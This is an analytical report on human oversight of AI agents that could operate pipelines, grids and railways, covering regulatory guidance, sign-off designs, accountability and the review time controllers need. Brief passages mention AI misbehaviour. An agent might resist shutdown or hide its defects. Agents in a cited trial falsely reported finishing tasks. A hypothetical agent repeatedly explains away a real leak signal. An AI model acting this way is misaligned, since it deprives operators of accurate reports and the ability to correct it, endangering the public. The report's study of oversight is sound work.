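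Emerald AI's software has more practical effect, though at data centres rather than in the control room. When a utility asks for a reduction in demand, the software turns the request into targets for computing, cooling, batteries and backup generators. The utility and the data centre agree beforehand on the size, notice and duration of any reduction, and the data centre sets minimum levels to protect critical work. According to Utility Dive, an Emerald AI executive said that utilities keep full dispatch authority. That is broadly true of the request, but the utility does not choose how the data centre meets it. If the system operator asks for 50 MW and gets only 30 MW, control-room staff have to find the remaining 20 MW elsewhere.

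Equipment vendors are adding agents too. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) reports that Emerson, which makes control systems for power and water plants, launched a group of agents in July 2026. The company says they help plant staff resolve problems faster.

| System | Task | Access to controls | Who approves the output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
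| CruxOCM software | Starts, stops and adjusts pipelines | Connects to the company's SCADA and reduces manual commands | A control-room operator starts the operation with one click | In production, according to CruxOCM |
| Genie at CAISO | Searches records and drafts outage summaries | None announced | CAISO staff who review outages | 2025 pilot, described by Latitude Media |
| SEA-IT | Interprets alarms and suggests responses | None announced on a live grid | The system operator answers yes or no | Research prototype, presented by Kroposki |
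| ERCOT's two tools | Forecast demand and battery charge; flag unusual prices | None announced | No approval process announced | In use, according to ERCOT |
| Emerald AI | Turns utilities' requests into targets for data centres | No direct control, according to the vendor | The utility makes the request, within limits agreed with the data centre | On offer to utilities, according to Utility Dive |
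| Santee Cooper's planned agents | Multi-step processes that the utility won't name | Undisclosed | Accountability stays with people, according to the utility | Planned, according to Utility Dive |
| Emerson's Ovation agents | Help plant staff resolve problems | None announced | No approval process announced | Launched in July 2026, according to Automation World |
| ControlRooms | Detects and troubleshoots plant problems | None announced | No approval process announced | Launched in September 2026, according to ControlRooms |

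Railways provide the least evidence of AI agents in control workflows. The energy management systems on US freight locomotives follow a planned speed profile under an engineer's supervision and do not decide which trains may use the track. Deutsche Bahn, the German national railway, has used AI on some suburban networks to suggest ways to limit delays, and dispatchers decide whether to follow the suggestions. No main-line railway appears to have announced an AI agent that can clear a signal, grant a track authority or release a closed track by itself. No grid company appears to have announced an agent with credentials to open breakers.

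Private trials may well be further along than public information suggests, because companies have little reason to publish what can operate their equipment. Utility Dive reports that in September 2026 New York's utility regulator ordered the companies it oversees to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, because the actual extent "remains unclear". The order defines AI broadly enough to include systems that only make predictions or recommendations, so if the companies answer fully, the inventory should cover an agent that ranks repairs as well as one that closes valves.

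## What AI rules and guidance require of the human overseer

Regulators wrote the duties of pipeline controllers, train dispatchers and power system operators without AI agents in mind. Since December 2025, cybersecurity agencies have issued two sets of guidance that deal with agents directly. The European Union's AI Act, a general AI law amended in July 2026, also sets duties for human oversight. A company that wants an agent to close valves or open breakers can consult these texts to learn what the agent's human supervisor must be able to do.

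### Industrial control: the guidance of December 2025

In their guidance of 3 December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies hold humans responsible for functional safety, meaning the physical safety of people and property around the equipment. They reason that people make the tools that keep equipment safe, and that AI is another of these tools.

The agencies' main advice on control is to limit AI's active control of equipment without a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the decision. They cite safety and latency, since an AI system may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing. They do not prohibit such control, and they set no threshold for it. They are firmer about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A company that followed this advice could let an agent built on a language model draft the shutdown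 of a leaking pipeline for a controller to judge, but could not let the agent decide by itself whether to shut the pipeline down.

Where AI updates control logic, the agencies recommend intervention points based on safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes in the state of the equipment. For example, if an agent adjusts the setpoints of a gas compressor, the company could make it wait for a person whenever the pressure comes within 2 bar of the limit, a second gauge gives a different reading from the first, or the compressor is about to start. The second gauge is the most useful of these against a faulty sensor, because it can trigger the wait even if the agent does not detect the fault.

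When AI only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest putting them through the company's existing process for approving changes. For example, an engineer would review an agent's proposal to raise a leak-alarm threshold from 5 to 10 per cent before any controller had to work with the new threshold.

The agencies also want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and they want the company to decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform to trigger the switch. But they warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Staff therefore need to practise manual control regularly.

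Finally, the log should identify the AI separately from users and other machines. An investigator could then see that the agent drafted the command at 2:11 a.m. and the controller released it a minute later. This modest technical change protects the controller from being held accountable for commands they never saw.

This guidance is voluntary. The agencies ask for commitment from senior leaders and clear roles for everyone who develops, deploys or uses the AI, partly to avoid confusion after an incident. They do not specify which role should answer for the agent's actions. One company could hold the controller on shift accountable and another the engineer who configured the agent, and both would be following the guidance.

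### AI agents: the guidance of May 2026

Six agencies from five countries, again including CISA, published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) on 1 May. The guidance covers agents in ordinary IT systems and refers readers to the December document for governance in industrial control, so applying its details to a control room is an inference.

The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad access to critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a plain reading, this advice rules out using an agent to shut a gas main, even if a person approves the action.

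The agencies use the term "accountability risk" for the difficulty of tracing what caused an agent's action. An agent may start secondary tasks or create further agents that staff cannot see. It may act differently when given the same prompt, so repeating the prompt may not reproduce the error. Its logs can be so long and repetitive that the important entry is hard to find. In the agencies' example, several agents work together to approve payments or update records, something goes wrong, and nobody can tell which agent or design choice caused it.

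The outage-planning agents being tested in California work in a similar chain. If they missed a transformer, an investigator with a good log might trace the omission to the agent that extracts keywords. The company would then know what to repair, but not which person should have caught the omission. Identifying that person is the harder part of accountability, and the agencies discuss it much less.

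The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say an agent should not carry out high-impact actions without a person's prior approval. Their examples include system resets, network egress (sending data out of the network) and the deletion of critical records. Requests to delete logs should stay in quarantine until a person has reviewed them. None of these examples involves operating a valve or a breaker, but the agencies also tell organisations to classify each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Disconnecting a transmission line would rank high on impact under any sensible classification.

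The people who design or run the system, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. In the earlier leak example, an agent that found valve 7 stuck should therefore ask the controller again before closing valve 8 instead.

For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend agreement among several agents as well as human approval. Agreement adds little if all the agents read the same faulty meter, and it could make the controller more confident than the evidence warrants. The agencies also want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. This works better for office software than for a pipeline, where an agent might stop halfway through a shutdown, with the pumps off and only one of two valves closed. An operating company would need to work out in advance where an agent can safely pause in each sequence.

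Under the guidance, organisations should define legal accountability and "risk ownership" in their policies and clearly assign responsibility for errors. This goes a little further than the December text, but each organisation still chooses the person responsible.

### The overseer under Articles 14 and 26

The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems and divides the duties between two parties. The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must build it so that people can oversee it (Article 14). The deployer, which uses the system and will usually be the operating company, must assign people to oversee it (Article 26). According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), an organisation that creates its own agent for a high-risk purpose can also become a provider. A grid company that became one would have both sets of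 duties.

Article 14, in the text reproduced by INNOQ's *Article 14*, requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable them to do five things, which on a gas pipeline might look like this:

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do. The controller knows that the agent has never handled two leaks at once.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.
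3. Interpret the output correctly. The controller can see that the estimated leak location depends on a single meter.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The second ability, awareness of automation bias, is the weakest protection, since a controller can understand the bias and still accept a bad recommendation. The fifth, the ability to stop the system, needs careful design. If an agent has been adjusting a compressor every few seconds, stopping the agent leaves the compressor at its last setting while the pressure keeps changing. Something else has to take over, so the December guidance's fallback to conventional automation is a useful addition to the stop button.

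The European Commission's *Article 14* also has a two-person rule, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act has no equivalent for cutting off a city's gas, so a company may let one person approve that alone. The Bad Aibling collision, in which one distracted dispatcher overrode the signalling, is a reason to consider requiring a second person anyway.

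Article 26, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. A controller who must phone a manager before rejecting the agent's plan arguably lacks that authority. Article 26 does not mention time, though one could argue that "support" includes enough staff to give each overseer time to think, or that nobody can oversee a system effectively without that time. Both readings are sensible, but a company could dispute either.

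Neither article requires a person to approve each action. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) points out that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. It distinguishes a person who must approve an action before it happens from one who watches and can interrupt. A high-risk system could comply with either arrangement. The paper also criticizes such laws more broadly for setting wide boundaries and rarely working out the operational detail. The Commission is due to write guidelines on applying both articles, which may supply some of that detail.

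### Which grid, gas and rail systems the Act covers

An AI system used in the supply of electricity or gas is high-risk if its provider intends it as a "safety component". The European Union's July amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), redefined that term. A safety component is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or would endanger them if it failed. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or automation unrelated to safety do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the Act merely by calling a valve-closing agent an efficiency tool.

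The list of utilities covers water, gas, heating and electricity but does not mention oil. On a plain reading, an agent on a crude-oil pipeline, as in the 2:10 a.m. example, would fall outside this part of the Act, even though a rupture could do as much harm as one on a gas line.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples of what counts:

| System | High-risk in the draft? |
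|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown | Yes |
| Warns the grid control centre of a likely outage | No |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for a person to check | No |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No |
| Predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No |

The first and third rows are hard to tell apart because a person checking an anomaly is usually about to make a decision. The difference may be that the first system supports critical functions, but a vendor could describe much the same software to fit either row.

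The reasoning behind the second row is also weaker than it looks, because it covers false alarms but not missed ones. The European Commission argues that the warning is only one precaution among several, and that a false warning does not create an outage. But a tool that begins as one precaution among several may become the one that everybody relies on. In Ohio in 2003, control-room staff took the silence of a failed alarm system to mean that the grid was healthy.

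The Commission's draft guidelines give no example of an agent that prepares a shutdown and waits for sign-off. Human approval would not exempt such an agent, since Data Protection Report quotes the Commission as saying that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". An agent that proposes emergency valve closures on a gas line is intended to reduce a risk to people, so it would probably be high-risk whether or not a controller released the commands. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission published this draft in May, before the new definition took effect. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) reported that the final version was due by the end of 2026.

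The Act's infrastructure list includes road traffic but not railways. The Act instead deals with rail through its list of product laws, which includes the EU directive on the compatibility of national rail systems. Most of the Act, including Articles 14 and 26, does not apply directly to safety components under that directive. Rail legislation is supposed to incorporate requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 "in due course", according to the European Union's explanation of the amendments.

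That range includes Article 14 but not Article 26. Future rail rules should therefore require suppliers to build signalling AI that people can oversee, but the Act does not require lawmakers to copy the duty to assign competent people with the authority to oversee it. Existing rail law already makes infrastructure managers responsible for running their part of the system safely, which may partly fill this gap. An agent that only advises a signaller on which train should go first may not be part of a regulated product, and could fall outside both routes.

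### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The duties for high-risk grid and gas systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to the regulation, the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were behind schedule.

The EU AI Act's oversight requirements for high-risk systems in products are now due to apply from 2 August 2028. For rail, however, they will apply only once rail legislation includes them. The provision requiring EU lawmakers to take the requirements into account has applied since 27 July 2026.

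The high-risk duties apply to an agent put into service before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private grid company could therefore install an agent in November 2027 and run it for years without Articles 14 and 26 applying. Replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change, which would give the company a reason to keep an outdated one.

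Until December 2027, the Act's main general duty towards control-room staff concerns AI literacy. The amendments weakened this duty, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amendments did not change Article 26's stricter requirement of competence.

### A named person with time to decide

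None of the three texts requires a named person with enough time to decide. They differ in how close they come.

| | December 2025 guidance | May 2026 guidance | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Advisory | Binding |
| Who oversees | Control-room operators and engineers, for critical actions | Human reviewers, for high-impact actions | People assigned by the deployer |
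| Authority | Points at which a person can intervene | Approval before the action | Power to override and stop the system |
| Information | Clear explanations and logs | Logs of actions and sources | Ability to interpret the output and know its limits |
| Time to decide | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum |
| Who answers afterwards | Left to the company | Left to the company's policy | The provider and deployer, for their own duties |

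The AI Act comes closest to requiring an identifiable overseer, because Article 26 makes a company assign oversight to actual people and give them authority. But the company could assign one person to oversee thirty agents, or give the task to a whole department without recording who was doing it on a particular night. An inspector might object that such oversight was not effective, but could not cite a numerical limit to support the objection.

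The earlier guidance from CISA and its partners warns of fast-escalating trouble, and the May guidance adds that agents can outpace human monitoring. Neither recommends that companies measure how long a reviewer needs. The 2009 US pipeline rule goes further on this point than any of the AI texts, because it requires companies to check every year that controllers have enough time to react to their alarms.

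## Where sign-off authority can sit

The AI rules mostly leave each operating company to choose who oversees an agent. That choice depends partly on how the sector's own rules would classify the agent. No regulator of pipelines, railways or power grids has decided whether an agent that closes a valve or opens a breaker is a tool, a worker, a superior who overrules the person at the console, or automatic protection. All four classifications are inferences from rules written for people and conventional automation, and who is accountable depends on which one applies.

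### Four readings of an agent's action

Each cell gives who would answer, then where the wording resists.

| Reading | Pipelines | Railways | Power grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool the control-room operator uses | The controller. The rule keeps the controller's duties in place but does not say who answers for the automation's own mistake. | The dispatcher. A human employee must grant a track authority, so an agent can only draft it. | The system operator who approved the command. A command the agent issues alone does not come from "operating personnel". |
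| An unqualified worker under supervision | The qualified person who directs and observes the work. The rule covers "individuals". | The dispatcher pilot, if they failed to take appropriate action. The rule covers an employee who is working towards qualification. | The certified operator at that position. The rule covers "personnel". |
| A party that supersedes the controller | Whoever overrules the controller. PHMSA describes these people as qualified individuals, which software is not. | No matching rule for dispatchers. Positive train control can overrule a driver, but only to slow or stop the train. | The company that issued the overriding instruction. On a literal reading, nobody has to obey one that no person approved. |
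| Automatic protection with approved settings | The company, for the settings; the controller, for watching the line. An agent has no fixed setting to verify. | The railroad, under its safety plan. The plan must analyse in advance how the system could fail. | The company whose planners designed the scheme. An agent that picks which customers to cut off has no settings to check. |

An agent can be treated as a tool when it advises or carries out exact orders. PHMSA says that a field technician who moves a valve on a controller's direction is not a controller. An agent that closes valve 7 on the controller's order is in much the same position, but the comparison fails if the agent chooses which valve to close.

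Treating an AI agent as supervised has the advantage of keeping a qualified person responsible. But that person must be present and watching, as under NERC's rule for uncertified staff. On the railways, this interpretation would lose its main support if the government rescinded dispatcher certification.

Letting an agent supersede a controller's decision can leave a gap in accountability. Suppose a controller decides to keep the pumps running and the agent stops them anyway. PHMSA's guidance makes people who overrule a controller responsible for the result, but software cannot take on that responsibility, and the guidance does not assign it to whoever gave the software its powers. A company would be wise to forbid agents to overrule controllers and to reserve that power for fixed protection whose settings an engineer can inspect.

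A regulator should not let a company treat an agent as automatic protection when deciding how fast it may act, but as a tool when deciding who is accountable. The controller would then answer for a decision they had no part in. If the company wants the agent to act without waiting for the controller, as automatic protection does, the people who approved the agent's settings should answer for them.

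### Five places for the signature

A company can ask for sign-off at five points. The control-room operator can approve each action, or can instead have a *veto window*, a fixed period to stop an automated action before it takes effect. Engineers can approve an *operating envelope*, the limits within which automation may act without further approval. Someone can approve each change to the agent, and an executive can accept the deployment as a whole.

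| Sign-off | What the signer must know | How fast the agent may act | Actions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | The state of the equipment, the evidence and the alternatives | No faster than the person decides | Rare and serious ones, such as restarting a line after a leak alarm |
| Veto window | That a countdown is running, and what happens when it ends | When the window closes | Reversible steps towards a safe state, such as slowing a pump |
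| Operating envelope | How the equipment behaves at the limits, and what the agent could do inside them | At machine speed, up to the limit | Frequent small adjustments, and urgent protective steps with a clear trigger |
| Each change to the agent | What changed, and how the new version performed in tests | No delay in operation, but updates wait | Diagnosis, alarm ranking and other work that sends no command |
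| Executive acceptance | The worst credible failure, and the staff and money the safeguards need | No direct limit | Starting, extending or ending the use of an agent |

In the hypothetical 2:10 a.m. leak alarm, it matters a great deal who has to sign off. The agent has drafted commands to stop the pumps and close valves 6 and 7, but the recalibrated meter at station B may be wrong.

If the controller has to approve each action, the agent can't act until they decide. When a pipeline is leaking two cubic metres of oil a minute, a three-minute decision could lose six cubic metres, which may be acceptable if it avoids a needless shutdown. It is a worse problem if the agent drafts three commands and the controller can only approve them together. Stopping the pumps makes sense even on weak evidence, because the controller can restart them later. Closing the valves is a separate decision, so the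 controller should be able to approve the commands one at a time.

Baum and colleagues argue that requiring a person to approve every action defeats the purpose of having an agent. Their example is an agent that answers a researcher's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Their argument is a good reason not to require approval for every small pump adjustment, but a much weaker reason not to require it for a pipeline shutdown, which is rare enough for a person to consider properly.

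With a two-minute veto window, the agent would announce at 2:11 that it will stop the pumps at 2:13 unless the controller objects. Silence may mean that the controller agrees, is on the telephone, or has gone for coffee. PHMSA leaves companies to arrange cover for short breaks, taking into account how far away the controller is, for how long, and whether the alarms are audible. Its guidance on handovers also allows for control rooms that are unattended for part of the day, so the countdown could expire in an empty room without anyone having approved the shutdown.

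The software should therefore make the controller acknowledge the countdown, and log an unacknowledged one as "no decision". The controller would answer for a countdown they acknowledged and let run. Whoever decided that the software could act without a reply would answer for countdowns nobody acknowledged. It is defensible for the software to stop the pumps if nobody objects, but not to restart them, given that most of the oil at Marshall escaped during restarts.

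With an operating envelope, engineers decide months in advance when the agent may act. Suppose they have approved a rule that the agent may stop the pumps if the flow is more than 5 per cent short and an independent gauge shows pressure falling by more than 5 per cent in five minutes. At 2:10 the flow is 8 per cent short and the pressure is down 7.5 per cent, so the agent stops the pumps within seconds and the controller turns to the valves. To approve the rule, the engineers had to know that the pumps can stop safely at any flow the line carries and that no single fault could make both instruments give false readings, but they did not have to foresee this leak. A separate program should enforce the limits, because the agent might misread them.

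Baum and colleagues favour this kind of advance sign-off. They think the document should set out the agent's limits, its purpose, what it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand back to a person, such as when a valve sticks.

They also describe how such an arrangement can fail without a single obvious breach. In their example, a correspondence agent declines meetings, each for a good reason, but the refusals fall mostly on students who need supervision. A pipeline agent could similarly dismiss a small shortfall at station B every few nights, each time with a plausible explanation, until controllers stopped trusting that meter's readings. Reviewing the dismissals one by one would not reveal the pattern, so someone has to review them together and revise the limits.

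Approval of changes to the agent matters most when the agent does nothing. Suppose the vendor updated the model last week, and the new version gives more weight to maintenance records. At 2:10 it finds the recalibration, wrongly concludes that the meter is faulty and drafts no commands. The controller has nothing to approve or veto, and the agent has stayed inside its envelope. An engineer could have caught the model's error before installation by replaying past leaks with a recent meter repair added to the records.

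PHMSA's guidance offers a partial precedent. It requires companies to verify safety-related values that software calculates, as well as direct readings, and to verify them again even when only the display changes. By inference, an agent's estimated leak rate would need the same check. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) would also put changes to an agent's prompts, tools and reference documents through formal change management. The paper addresses small and medium-sized businesses, and it lists safety-critical production control among the unsuitable places to start with agents. Its checklist is sensible for a pipeline, but it doesn't show that pipelines are ready for agents.

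The executive who accepted the deployment is asleep at 2:10, so they answer for earlier choices, such as whether one controller was watching three pipelines and whether the company paid to repair the motor on valve 7. Their signature means little if they saw only a summary that left out the worst case. The most useful thing an executive can do is refuse to approve a deployment. Baum and colleagues hold that if people cannot genuinely oversee a system, the company should delay using it rather than lower the standard of oversight.

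### One owner for each decision

These forms of sign-off work better together because each person can catch problems another would miss. The controller can notice a strange reading during a shift but needs the engineer to test the model, and the engineer cannot know that a crew will be at valve 7 next Tuesday. DeBardeleben's general rule for combining them is that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor.

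Sharma and Pursiainen also recommend combining several kinds of oversight. They would leave millisecond balancing of a power grid to automation, let a person supervise steady operation with the power to override, and require approval before the system restores service or reconfigures the network. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits. This division is sensible, but people can seldom write good limits during a crisis, so most of that work has to happen beforehand. The four modes also don't include a separate one for approving a new version of the model.

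Combining sign-offs has a cost. The controller may assume that the engineers checked the diagnosis, while the engineers assume that the controller will. The company can reduce this risk by dividing the response into decisions and giving each one a single owner. For the leak, the division might look like this:

| Decision | Owner | What the record must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Let an agent stop pumps on this line | A named executive | The powers accepted, the staffing assumed and an expiry date |
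| Set the 5 per cent triggers | A named pipeline engineer | The version in force and the calculations behind it |
| Install the model in use that night | A named change approver | What changed, the tests and the failures found |
| Dismiss or accept the meter reading | The controller, if the screen shows the agent's choice; otherwise the engineer who let the agent choose | The readings, the agent's reason and who could see it |
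| Close valves 6 and 7 | The controller on shift | The original draft, any edits and the time of release |

The fourth decision is the easiest to overlook because the SCADA log doesn't record it. The record should also take the valve's position from field instruments rather than from the agent's report. Baum and colleagues cite a trial in which researchers attacked working agents and found that some reported finishing a task when the system showed they had not.

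Separating the agent's actions from people's in the log may take some work. Koch and Wellbrock cite a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 68 per cent of organisations could not clearly distinguish what people did from what AI agents did. NERC requires grid companies to keep evidence of who staffed each position for three years or the time since their last audit, whichever is longer. The same period would be a reasonable minimum for the agent's version history, since an auditor would need both records to work out who decided what.

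A shift change can leave two people responsible for a decision, or no one. Suppose the alarm sounds at 5:55 a.m. and the day controller takes over at 6:00. The outgoing controller has released the pump stop but not the valve closures. The handover should list every draft awaiting approval, every countdown still running and every reading the agent has dismissed. Countdowns should stop at the handover and resume once the incoming controller has acknowledged them. Otherwise the incoming controller could have only twenty seconds left to object. PHMSA's handover procedure applies when control passes from one person to another, so a controller who left the agent in charge during a coffee break would not have handed over control and would still be responsible for whatever happened.

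When a vendor supplies the agent, the people involved may include some whom the control room never meets. Under PHMSA's guidance, when an owner contracts out the running of a pipeline, the control-room rules apply to every company that meets the legal definition of an operator. A vendor that only sells software probably would not meet that definition, but one that runs the agent from its own premises and sends commands to the valves might.

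A vendor's engineer can also take over the control room's role without realizing it. If the engineer logs in during the leak and tells the agent to close valve 8 against the controller's wishes, they have superseded the controller and, by inference, would need matching qualifications. A contract should forbid this or name the people who may do it.

The contract should also bar the vendor from updating the model without the company's approval. Without that approval, no one inside the company would own the third decision in the table. The vendor should still answer for product defects and for weaknesses it knew about but did not disclose.

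### Can anyone answer for what a machine chose?

These arrangements assume that a person can fairly answer for an action that an agent selected. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) denied this for machines that learn. He argued that responsibility requires control, and that the maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through an operating manual that specifies what the machine will do. The user answers for harm the machine causes while following the manual, and the maker answers if it departs from the manual. A machine that keeps learning in service has no such manual. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the maker can truthfully say that nobody could have predicted it.

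Matthias argued that supervision does not solve the problem of responsibility when the machine knows more than the supervisor or works too fast to follow. If an expert could check every result, there would often be no need for the machine. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

Part of Matthias's argument need not apply in a control room, because the operating company decides whether the agent keeps learning. A company that freezes the model and approves each change has something closer to a manual for the agent. A frozen model can still surprise people, so the engineers who approve its operating limits must know that nothing it can do within them will burst the pipe. They do not have to predict each action. If they cannot establish that the limits are safe, Matthias's argument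 holds and the agent should not act alone. Companies can realistically give up such an agent, since they already run pipelines without one.

Another option is to hold the agent itself accountable. DeBardeleben considers whether future AI systems could care enough about their own survival for penalties to deter them, and warns that such a system might resist shutdown or hide its defects. An agent with a reason to hide errors, such as a misread meter, would be poorly suited to a control room.

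Twenty years after Matthias, Kiener argued in *AI and Responsibility* that the problem is too much responsibility rather than too little. Kiener distinguishes having to answer for a harm from deserving blame for it. People must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener's example is a careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The family may ask the driver to account for what happened, and the driver would wrong them further by dismissing it as bad luck.

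On this view, people are not excused because others also contributed. If the agent dismissed a real leak, the technician who recalibrated the meter, the engineer who set the limits, the vendor's developers and the controller might all have to answer for the mistake. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also denies that autonomous AI causes a responsibility gap.

Kiener recognises that when many people are responsible, it is impractical to hold them all answerable, but arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. Assigning decisions in advance does much to resolve this dilemma, because if the envelope proves wrong, it is not arbitrary to hold answerable the engineer who approved it and could have refused.

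Kiener also suggests that people can take responsibility by declaring it, which gives others permission to hold them to account. The earlier paper *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* asks whether such a declaration could close the gap by itself. For an executive accepting an agent, a declaration seems useful but limited. It lets others question the executive, but it cannot tell the executive what the controller saw on the screen.

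Kiener's account is less useful for preventing the next accident. In one example, a user's settings make a self-driving car accelerate, and a developer's faulty backup would have done the same if the settings had not. Kiener concludes that only the user has to answer, because the backup caused nothing. An accident investigator would have to examine the backup too. If valve 8 would also have stuck, someone should explain why, even though nobody tried to close it that night.

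The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judge human control by what a system responds to, rather than by whether a person was present when it acted. Baum and colleagues summarize their account as two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must *track* the relevant human reasons, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. It must also be possible to *trace* its actions to at least one person who understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. Having a controller who approves everything meets neither condition. Well-designed limits on what the agent may do could meet them without anyone approving individual actions, such as stopping a pump.

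A company can partly test for tracking, for example by telling the agent in a simulation that a crew is working beside valve 7 and checking whether the plan changes. But the account doesn't settle whose reasons should count when a controller wants to stop the line and a manager wants to finish a delivery. Baum and colleagues tie the reasons to the roles people hold, which helps only if the company has decided which role prevails. During a suspected leak, the controller's role should prevail.

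Tracing responsibility for an agent's actions is hard because the people who know its weaknesses are often not the people who must answer for its failures. For example, the vendor's developers may know that the model handles recalibrated meters badly but not expect to answer for a spill, while the controller who does expect to answer has never heard of the weakness. The person who approves changes to the agent is well placed to have both the knowledge and the duty, provided that the vendor discloses the test failures and the company gives that person the power to refuse changes.

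### Protection, or someone to blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives control-room staff good reason to be wary of being named as the person who signs off. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system the nearest person may absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Writing about the crash, Elish points out that under the certification rules an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed. A veto window could work the same way. If the procedure allows the controller 30 seconds to object and the software provides them, any failure to object looks like the controller's fault, even if nobody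 could have understood the problem in that time.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the manufacturer, rather than the technicians, faced the lawsuits. Elish notes that the harm came to light only after months of inquiry and that the technicians had no way to see the fault. Pipeline ruptures and train collisions are sudden and public, so the people closest to them are more exposed to blame. But Elish studies public perceptions through a few chosen cases, which cannot show how common the pattern is. At Bellingham the vice president and the supervisor received heavier sentences than the controller, and at Bad Aibling the dispatcher did control the outcome.

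A company can test whether a named role matters by imagining the procedure without it. If no controller had to release the valve closures, the valves might close because of a faulty meter, so that role provides a safeguard. But if a controller is listed as "responsible" for a pump stop that takes two seconds, removing the name would change only who faces legal claims, and the pipeline would operate the same way. An executive's name matters if the executive can refuse the deployment or pay for a second controller, but not if the signature is a formality.

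The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona is a harder case. A self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking down. According to Elish, the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. The safety driver's role was more than a formality, since watching the road might have prevented the death. But Uber had assigned one person to monitor a car that mostly drove itself, which people are known to do badly. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Punishing the driver may have been fair, but it could not fix the disabled braking or the design of the job.

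Making one person accountable for the whole outcome protects the public poorly, because no one person controls the model, the limits, the staffing and the valve. Assigning each decision to a named person is more likely to protect the public, provided that person can refuse to sign off and the company must act on the refusal. There is little direct evidence that this reduces accidents, and the dispute over certifying US train dispatchers has produced none.

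## How much time the reviewer has

A controller who may refuse an agent's plan still needs time to work out whether to refuse it. That time is shorter than the time before the damage, because instruments, messages and machinery use up part of it. What is left is the time budget:

time budget = time to harm − detection − communication − equipment movement

*Time to harm* runs from the start of the fault to the damage the company wants to prevent. *Detection* is the time before an instrument or program raises an alarm. *Communication* is the time the proposal takes to reach the reviewer plus the time the approved command takes to reach the equipment. *Equipment movement* is how long the pumps take to run down or the valves to close.

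Sign-off is feasible only if a slow but realistic review fits within the time available. If reviews take four minutes on average and only four minutes are available, many decisions will come too late. The 95th percentile, the time within which reviewers finish 19 out of 20 reviews, is a better figure to use than the average. For the time to harm, a company should plan for a fast leak rather than a typical one. The 30-minute US deadline for closing rupture valves can't replace this calculation, because it starts only when the company identifies the rupture.

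### Timing the 2:10 a.m. leak alarm

In this invented example, the pipe starts leaking oil at 2:05 a.m. at a steady two cubic metres a minute. A ditch beside it can hold 60 cubic metres before oil runs into a river. About 20 cubic metres will drain out of the pipe after the valves close, so they must close within 20 minutes, before more than 40 cubic metres have escaped.

| Part of the calculation | Minutes | Clock |
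|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | 20 | 2:05 to 2:25 |
| Detection | −5 | Alarm at 2:10 |
| Communication: one minute for the agent's draft, one for the commands to arrive | −2 | Draft at 2:11 |
| Equipment movement: two minutes for the pumps, then four for the valves | −6 | Must start by 2:19 |
| Time budget | 7 | 2:11 to 2:18 |

Suppose that in simulator exercises controllers take four minutes on average to review such a plan, but one review in twenty takes more than nine, usually because the controller phones station B about the recalibrated meter. The average review would finish with three minutes to spare, but the longer ones would finish too late, even though they are probably better reviews. On these numbers, the company should not rely on the controller's approval to keep oil out of the river.

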